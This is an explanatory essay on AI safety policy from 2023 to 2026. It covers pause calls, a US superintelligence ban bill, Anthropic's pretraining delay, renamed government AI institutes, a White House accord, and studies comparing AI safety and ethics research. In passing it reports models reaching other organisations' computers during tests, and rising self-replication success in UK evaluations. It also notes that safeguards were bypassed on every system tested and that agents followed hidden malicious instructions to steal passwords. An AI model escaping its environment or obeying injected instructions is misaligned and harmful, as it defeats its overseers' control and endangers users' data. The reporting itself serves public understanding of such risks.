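No leading laboratory announced a six-month halt in 2023, and no government imposed one. Google continued training its Gemini models, and in December it said the largest outperformed GPT-4 on most tests.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement that demanded much more than its 2023 letter. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a ban, not another temporary pause.

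More than 700 people, including Prince Harry and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed the call to halt superintelligence development when it launched, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000. The call warned of much more than extinction. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) lists mass unemployment and the loss of freedom, dignity and human control.

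There was a practical case for that breadth. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, found that messages centred on extinction had not produced lasting public action. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between an extinction story and their own lives. Concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction competes poorly for public attention. That would be a problem for the people who wrote the letters, but it would also weaken the accusation that they were taking all of that attention.

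On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

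The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than Bostrom did. He meant an intellect far beyond the best human minds, while Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that some of today's models qualify.

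Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to an article in the magazine Reason (November 2026). The same article argued that the original bill would criminalise today's AI.

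Sanders offers a small piece of evidence about distraction, because he took up both who profits from AI and whether it might escape control. In June, three months before he proposed the ban, he introduced a bill to tax the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a public fund.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment before training began, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

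In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". Anthropic's delay was public, but it involved only one company, and outsiders could not easily verify it. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was safety-washing, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would expose a trick like that.

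In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project reported that, in the group's model, the delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thought slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the postponed training with better methods. The delay may therefore set Anthropic back a good deal against its competitors while giving the world very little extra time.

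Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each new leading model, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expected this promise to have more effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development. Häggström called the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it" in the subtitle of *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

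These numbers reflect a disagreement about how long safety will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence. He thinks the world needs many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing.

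## Government safety institutes and their new names, 2023–2026

On 1 November 2023, officials from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England for an "AI Safety Summit" hosted by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. A week earlier, Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test the most advanced models and study their risks. On the day the summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the United States would set up its own institute.

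The two governments gave their institutes the same name but meant different things by "safety", and by mid-2025 both had removed the word from the names.

### Two definitions in one afternoon

The British government was thinking mainly of models that did not exist yet. In its founding paper, its safety institute said its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as "the safe development of frontier AI", which meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the best ones of the day.

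The countries at the summit agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the issues they considered "critically important". They also identified "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which were the misuse of very capable models and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The joint work they planned covered only the frontier and included nothing further on bias.

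In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris proposed a wider definition of AI safety that covered "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions. She began with cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, which people often called the existential threats of AI. She then asked whether AI's harms were not also existential for an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition.

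Her question uses "existential" in a second sense. Losing a health plan can ruin a life, but it is not in the same category as extinction, and comparing them would not help an official divide a small staff between the two. Her definition was more useful because it gave a single institute reason to work on both. However, both of her examples of threats to humanity involve people misusing AI. She did not mention a machine escaping its makers' control, although the countries at Bletchley had.

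### "A missed opportunity"

Two days before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the signatories, who included trade union confederations from Britain, America and Europe, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. They called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted the government to address cases where people lose a job because of an algorithm or a lender profiles them by postcode. The lending case is close to the mortgage example that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used.

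Other critics faulted Sunak's own government. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped organise the letter, said British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale". ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called on Britain to halt its mass surveillance systems.

The complaint about the guest list is hard to answer because company executives had seats, while the unions said they lacked proper representation. The complaint about the subject is weaker, since a two-day meeting has to leave most things out and no other summit was dealing with loss of control. But Sunak had called it the AI Safety Summit rather than a summit on frontier models, so a trade unionist could reasonably conclude that his government did not consider unfair dismissal by software a safety matter.

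### From Safety to Action to Impact

Later hosts chose other titles. The next meeting, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit, and the leaders there treated innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety. But sixteen companies in Seoul each promised to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. Many of the company safety frameworks that Silva examined in 2026 stem from this promise.

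France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. About sixty countries signed its closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement lists six priorities and mentions safety in one of them, which is to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

J.D. Vance, the American vice president, told the meeting on 11 February that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. He said that building, not hand-wringing about safety, would win the future. These lines introduced an argument against regulation, aimed largely at the European Union, though people have quoted them ever since as a rejection of the whole subject. Vance said that when a big company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the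 company, a suspicion that many critics of the 2023 letters shared. He also granted that safety concerns did not all "go out the window".

Vance did warn against authoritarian governments that steal AI or use it for surveillance. He also wanted AI free of "ideological bias", by which he meant political slant, and his example was a program that had drawn George Washington as a black man. Harris and Vance both objected to bias in AI, but they would have agreed on hardly any examples of it.

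Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. Britain said that the statement did not deal properly with national security and, as Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports, that it lacked "practical clarity". The article takes the refusal as a hint that Britain would follow America towards innovation without regulation, but that reading leaves out the national security objection. Britain objected partly that the text was too weak on danger, which was not Vance's complaint.

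India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries endorsed its declaration, this time including Britain and the United States. "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI is one of the declaration's seven themes; others include access to computing power, skills and economic growth. The declaration relies on voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

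The shift in the titles is real, though it partly reflects which governments attended. Many of those in New Delhi had no frontier laboratory to supervise and were more worried about having no access to AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review of the risks commissioned by the countries at Bletchley and led by Yoshua Bengio, kept the word "safety" in its title. It came out before the Paris and New Delhi meetings.

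### Britain chooses "security"

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

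The announcement is unclear about how much was changing. It describes a "revitalised" institute whose focus will be "clearer than ever", but also quotes Kyle saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both names, said that it had focused on security from the start. The announcement also included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services, which made Anthropic a potential government supplier as well as a company whose models the institute tested.

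Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against people who intend harm. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* gives safety a wider scope that also includes chatbots that spread misinformation and the effects of AI on society. Under either definition, it is unclear whether a machine that resists its makers is a safety or a security problem, because there is no outside attacker but the machine may behave like a spy within the organisation.

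Kyle addressed this ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. He also said his department was now handling the work on bias through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

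The letter is much more reassuring about loss of control than about bias. Kyle could truthfully say that somebody was working on discrimination, but that work had far less support. The government had launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023 with up to £400,000 for companies, while the institute costs about £50 million a year.

### What the British institute did next

The founding paper of November 2023 lists four subjects for testing: whether models could help people do harm, for example with weapons or hacking; how well a model's safeguards held up; whether a model might deceive its overseers or copy itself; and "societal impacts". Under the last, the paper names manipulation, damage to democracy, privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The original plan therefore included bias, although Hogarth's account makes it sound as if it never did.

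In December 2025, ten months after the renaming, the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of tests. Most of the original list is there:

- **Hacking.** Models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, compared with roughly a tenth of the time early in 2024.
- **Safeguards.** Testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, but on some newer models it took them hours instead of minutes.
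- **Loss of control.** On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, the best success rate rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.
- **Society.** The institute studied political persuasion and surveyed people about emotional dependence. A third of the British participants had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

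Discrimination is no longer a separate subject. The rest of the work on society continued, and some of it, such as the survey on emotional support, is only loosely connected to security in the ordinary sense. In July 2025 the institute also started a £15 million fund for research on alignment, a subject the February announcement does not mention.

The institute's statement of purpose also changed. Before the renaming, its mission was to help governments understand "the safety of advanced AI systems". The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, refers on its web page to "the risks posed by advanced AI" and uses the word "security" there only in its name.

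### America chooses "standards and innovation"

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and has no power to regulate. Reports from Paris suggested that the institute might not last. TechCrunch wrote that week that the institute's biggest concern was being dismantled, and that Vance's speech had suggested this could happen.

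In March 2025, before the institute was renamed, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new version of their cooperation agreement. It dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills that partners should contribute. In the earlier version, NIST had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, but it now asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", the phrase Vance had used.

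On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards will no longer limit innovators. That evening he told an audience in Washington that people would go to the centre "voluntarily", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

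Lutnick's reason for the renaming does not fit the institute, which had never issued a binding rule. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models. Paulo Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, found the announcement somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting anybody.

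*Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the White House fact sheet that accompanied Harris's speech, lists tasks that can be compared with the centre's official tasks.

| | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Dangerous capabilities and other AI risks | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Discrimination, privacy, labels on AI-made content | Technical guidance for regulators | Not listed |
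| Regulation | Help for officials who write and enforce rules | Voluntary standards, and resistance to "burdensome" foreign rules |
| Other countries | Shared research with bodies such as the British institute | Tests of rivals' AI for hidden flaws and foreign influence, and American "dominance" of international standards |

The first row changed least. The centre could still ask a company for a model and check whether it would help somebody make a weapon. But the word "demonstrable" narrows the work, because many people worry that loss of control may be impossible to demonstrate until it is too late.

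In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It tested whether AI agents would follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given, such as a command to steal a user's password. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow them as agents that used leading American models. This is ordinary safety research, and users of the Chinese models would want to know the result, but a government that wanted customers to buy American models would also choose to publish it.

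The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. But it also called for research on "interpretability", which means finding out how models reach their answers, and "control", which means constraining models that may not follow instructions. Both are newer terms for concerns similar to those MIRI had raised earlier.

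### Retreat, narrowing or new label

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, sees the American renaming as a shift from public accountability and long-term caution to speed and competition between nations. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (AI Now Institute, 2025) similarly criticises Britain for the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, which it sees as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. It also warns that such systems have security weaknesses. Kyle described the partnership more modestly, as a way to assess what models could do in sciences with both civilian and military uses.

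Others saw the change as smaller. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* interpreted Lutnick's remarks as meaning that the centre would not abandon safety concerns. Kyle said that the institute's "renewed focus" would protect citizens. A narrower task makes sense for a body that specialises in testing models for dangerous abilities, since dealing with a biased hiring program requires different experts and usually a different regulator.

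In Britain the evidence mostly supports Hogarth. The institute kept nearly all of its programme, including its work on AI escaping human control. The clearest loss was its work on discrimination, which had never been central. The government had used "safety" to mean extreme risks in 2023, so it could replace the word with "security" without changing much. It would have been more candid to acknowledge that the institute's agenda had once included bias.

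The change went further in America, and Carvao's account of it is closer to the truth than MeriTalk's. Harris had defined safety broadly enough to cover both biological weapons and wrongful arrests. The new centre still worked on weapons risks but dropped harms like wrongful arrest, and it gained a duty to help American companies compete. The technical staff could continue many of the same tests, but the results were now meant more for companies and security agencies than for regulators.

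The Trump administration also did things in the name of "security" that it had rejected as "safety". On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which treats AI as both a strategic asset and something attackers can exploit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's main provision is a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this "a full circle", since Trump had revoked Biden's order 17 months earlier. Biden's order, however, had required developers to hand over the results of their safety tests.

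### Everything becomes "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14434, to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House said the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In December Trump said that AI was "not artificial, it's super", but that it might sometimes be too super and people had to be a little careful with it.

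The order does not limit the term to very capable systems. The law firm Wiley notes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. COMPAS, the program that scored defendants in Florida from 1 to 10, meets that definition, and so does a spam filter, so officials now have to use Bostrom's word for both.

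This is a problem for people who fear superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier, with their own definition of the term. A voter who hears that one politician wants to ban superintelligence and another has put the word on a government website might understandably think they mean the same thing. Nothing in the order suggests that Trump intended this confusion, and his stated reason was enthusiasm.

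Not everyone has adopted the new term. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. Giella found that most federal officials complied but that several departments used both terms, sometimes on the same page. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to enact, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

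### The Accord and its auditors

On the day of the order, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' computers during tests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes these incidents as the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and the Accord as industry self-regulation in response.

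The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
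3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

Alignment is part of the first layer, though it was not on the American centre's 2025 task list. A concern that Yudkowsky once discussed mainly on a web forum now appears in a document signed by a president. Mascellino does not list discrimination among the risks.

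The Accord creates no legal duties, though the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write its measures into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it "a start", and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In her 2023 speech, Harris had also described AI companies' existing voluntary commitments as a first step, arguing that without strong oversight some companies would put profit before the public.

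In early December the companies and the government's task force agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company must have its internal team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

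The deadlines are in an awkward order, because these auditors may start work a month before they have any minimum standards to apply. The company being audited will also write those standards itself, whereas a financial auditor applies rules that someone else wrote.

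## Are safety and ethics research two fields?

When the British government removed bias from its AI institute's list of subjects in 2025, it could say that other people were working on it. Most of them call their subject AI ethics. Whether AI ethics and AI safety are separate fields is partly a question of fact, and two pairs of researchers have tried to answer it by counting. One pair looked at who writes papers together, and the other compared what the papers say.

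### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller gathered 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences since 2020. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". Many of the matching papers were irrelevant, so they used a language model to check each title and abstract and discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers, with the yearly count rising from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

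They labelled a paper as safety if it had only safety terms, ethics if it had only ethics terms, and mixed if it had both. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labelled authors the same way, by adding up the terms in all of an author's papers, and then studied the collaborations of the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers.

Their main result was that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Network researchers call people's tendency to link up with others like themselves homophily, and measure it as the share of links between people of the same kind.

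Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo work on safety, and Dev, Eve and Finn on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written papers with one another. Dev has written with Eve, Eve with Finn, and Cleo with Dev. Five of these six links are within a camp, so homophily is 5/6, or 83 per cent. If the six had chosen co-authors at random, it would have been about 40 per cent, because only 6 of the 15 possible pairs are in the same camp.

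The share can also be calculated for each camp. Three of the four links involving a safety researcher stay inside the camp, or 75 per cent. For ethics it is two out of three, or 67 per cent. Both are lower than the overall 83 per cent because the paper by Cleo and Dev counts against each camp but only once in the total. Roytburg and Miller's figures for the real network were close to these, at 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics.

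The example leaves out the largest group in the real network. Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 (51 per cent) had used terms from both lists, and Roytburg and Miller classed them as mixed. Their three percentages are consistent only if both people in every link belong to a camp, so they must have assigned mixed authors to one camp or the other. They do not explain how.

Roytburg and Miller cannot simply have left out the mixed authors, because homophily would then be 100 per cent. Under their rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. If all of Cleo's papers contain only safety terms, so does the one she wrote with Dev, which means Dev cannot be a pure ethics author.

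The rule also inflates the result. It labels authors by the words in their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label because they share papers. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and found that so much homophily would hardly ever arise by chance. But shuffling also removes the matches that shared papers create, so the comparison cannot show how much of the 83 per cent comes from them. A better test would label each author in a pair using only the papers they wrote without the other.

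The 51 per cent figure is not very reliable either. A single stray term was enough to classify an author as mixed, and the safety list included words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation", so it probably overstates how many people work on both subjects. Fewer than one paper in ten used terms from both lists, and this count is more useful because it does not depend on how anyone sorted the authors.

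Roytburg and Miller also argue that a small number of people connect the two camps. They took pairs of one safety author and one ethics author and found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appeared on 88.1 per cent of these chains. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the results rank authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with safety and ethics, and arises because a few people in any science write with many others.

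Their figures for how many pairs of authors have a chain between them are more interesting:

| Pair of authors | Within 3 links | Within 5 links | Within 7 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

At three links, pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are the least likely to be connected, as one would expect of two separate camps. But at five links and beyond, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. This looks more like a fairly close-knit safety group next to a much looser ethics group than two closed camps.

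### What the papers say

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed papers as ethics or safety by their source, so that a paper's vocabulary did not decide its label. Their ethics set was all 1,770 papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 organisations and various individual researchers. The organisations included MIRI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute.

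This method would make the two groups of researchers look more alike than they are, because AIES welcomed work on value alignment from the start, so some of the "ethics" papers were about safety.

The vocabularies still differed a good deal. "Injustice", "facial recognition" and "recourse" (a way to challenge or change an automated decision) appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" almost only in the safety papers. The methods differed too. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in designing it, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics papers that did this.

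One of the two then read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and assigned each up to three kinds of risk. An ethics paper could receive a category from the safety list and the other way round. Seven problems came up often on both sides:

| Shared problem | What ethics papers ask | What safety papers ask |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque decisions | Can the person affected understand and challenge the decision? | Can engineers understand and control the model? |
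| Poorly specified systems | Do people and the system misunderstand each other in use? | Did the designers get the requirements wrong? |
| Unreliable tests | Do the tests measure fairness? | Do they measure robustness and dangerous abilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Undocumented training data | Whose work did the developers take? | What has the model memorised? |
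| Changing conditions | Does the system stay fair? | Does it keep working? |
| Malicious use | Can people misuse it, for example to impersonate someone? | Can attackers get round its safeguards? |

Some of this overlap comes from broad categories. Explaining AI includes both telling a rejected borrower what to change in her next application and tracing a calculation through a neural network, but someone who can do the first may not be able to help with the second. Safety and ethics researchers do share other problems. For example, people use the same methods to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules whether the result is a racist joke or instructions for a weapon.

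Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two literatures were growing more alike. They used a program that turns each abstract into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then treated the lists as arrows and took the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between safety papers and ethics papers rose over the years because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper, not the reverse.

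They warn that AI writing tools may explain part of the recent rise, because such tools make scientific prose more uniform. That effect should also have moved ethics papers towards the average safety paper, but they did not move in the same way, so the tools are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A change of subject probably matters more. Many of the older safety papers were about noisy data or simulated robots, while recent ones are often about language models that the public talks to, and researchers who study those models soon have to write about the people who use them.

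### How both results can be true

Researchers who never work together may still write about similar things, so co-authorship and text similarity measure different kinds of connection. Suppose a university team tests whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men, and a team at an AI company tests whether the same chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. Both teams write prompts, collect harmful answers, count the failures and see whether more training reduces them. A program that compares abstracts could rate the two teams' papers as very similar, even though the teams have never met.

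The two studies also drew on different papers. Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took much of their safety set from the websites of laboratories and institutes. Only Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured change over time. Roytburg and Miller call the division "growing", but they pooled all six years, so readers cannot tell from their figure of 83.1 per cent whether collaboration between the camps has become rarer or more common.

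Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share a subject or a conference but don't really engage with each other. This avoids conflict, but one side may reinvent what the other already knows, and problems that fall between them may get no attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer "critical bridging", in which researchers work together on shared problems and say openly where they disagree.

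Disagreement about methods may be one obstacle to collaboration. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Researchers in all disciplines agreed that the field needed more evidence of how AI affects people. But the technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than the others did and worked with other disciplines less often. Some of them were also uneasy about their own side's habits. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric", such as an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100.

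Most survey respondents came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose purpose is to bring the two groups together, so they were probably more open to each other than most. In a paper they presented there, Roytburg and Miller pointed out that even this conference's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### Was there ever one field?

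Roytburg and Miller call the division between AI safety and AI ethics a "schism". Emily Bender, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", had already objected to that word in a 2023 blog post, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". A schism is a split in something that was once whole, and Bender denied that the two had ever been one field.

The history mostly supports her. Neither MIRI nor the group that met in Montreal in 2014 to discuss fairness had broken away from the other. Roytburg and Miller themselves trace ethics research to different sources from safety research, namely critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. The closest the two fields come to a shared past is a few works that covered both, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's handbook chapter, which includes an example of a biased mortgage algorithm. Separate origins are no reason for the fields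 to stay apart, just as biochemists could combine biology and chemistry without showing that the two had once been a single science.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes a third candidate for the original field, arguing that AI safety continues the older work of engineers who made aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. It reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. The largest group was about systems that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour by AI agents and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

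They saw three dangers in treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk. It may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons. It may lead the public to think that nobody is working on ordinary failures. And people who find predictions of extinction unconvincing may resist safety measures in general.

The second and third of these are plausible, given how the open letters of 2023 were received. The review is weaker evidence about what AI safety has been. One of its search terms was "robust", a word that thousands of machine learning researchers use for programs that cope with messy data. It also left out online forums and most unpublished papers, where much of the writing about existential risk appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The review shows that a lot of engineering serves safety, but not that the people who made "AI safety" a familiar phrase were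 mainly doing that kind of work.

### How far the word has stretched

If engineers used the word "safety" first, then both later groups have stretched it, as *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues. The idea of concept creep comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed in 2016 that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later spread to new situations, such as offices and the internet, which Haslam called horizontal creep, and to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act that nobody intended, which he called vertical creep.

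Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that the term has since expanded horizontally, to new kinds of problem such as unjust social systems and existential risk, and vertically, to milder harms such as a user's low mood or loneliness as well as injury and trauma. They think the technology drove much of this expansion because a chatbot, unlike a valve or circuit breaker, can adapt to one lonely person while talking to millions of others.

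Fearnley and Habli do not say whether widening the definition of "safety" is good. A wider definition encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and obliges them to say which ones they mean when they call a system safe. But it can also make the word useless. Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, who said after the Bletchley summit that "safety" now covered "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that America's workplace safety agency, which deals with physical injuries, also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs.

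Albergotti's comparison is a good argument against giving every task to one agency, but a weaker one against a broad research field. Medicine covers both broken legs and depression, and different doctors can treat them.

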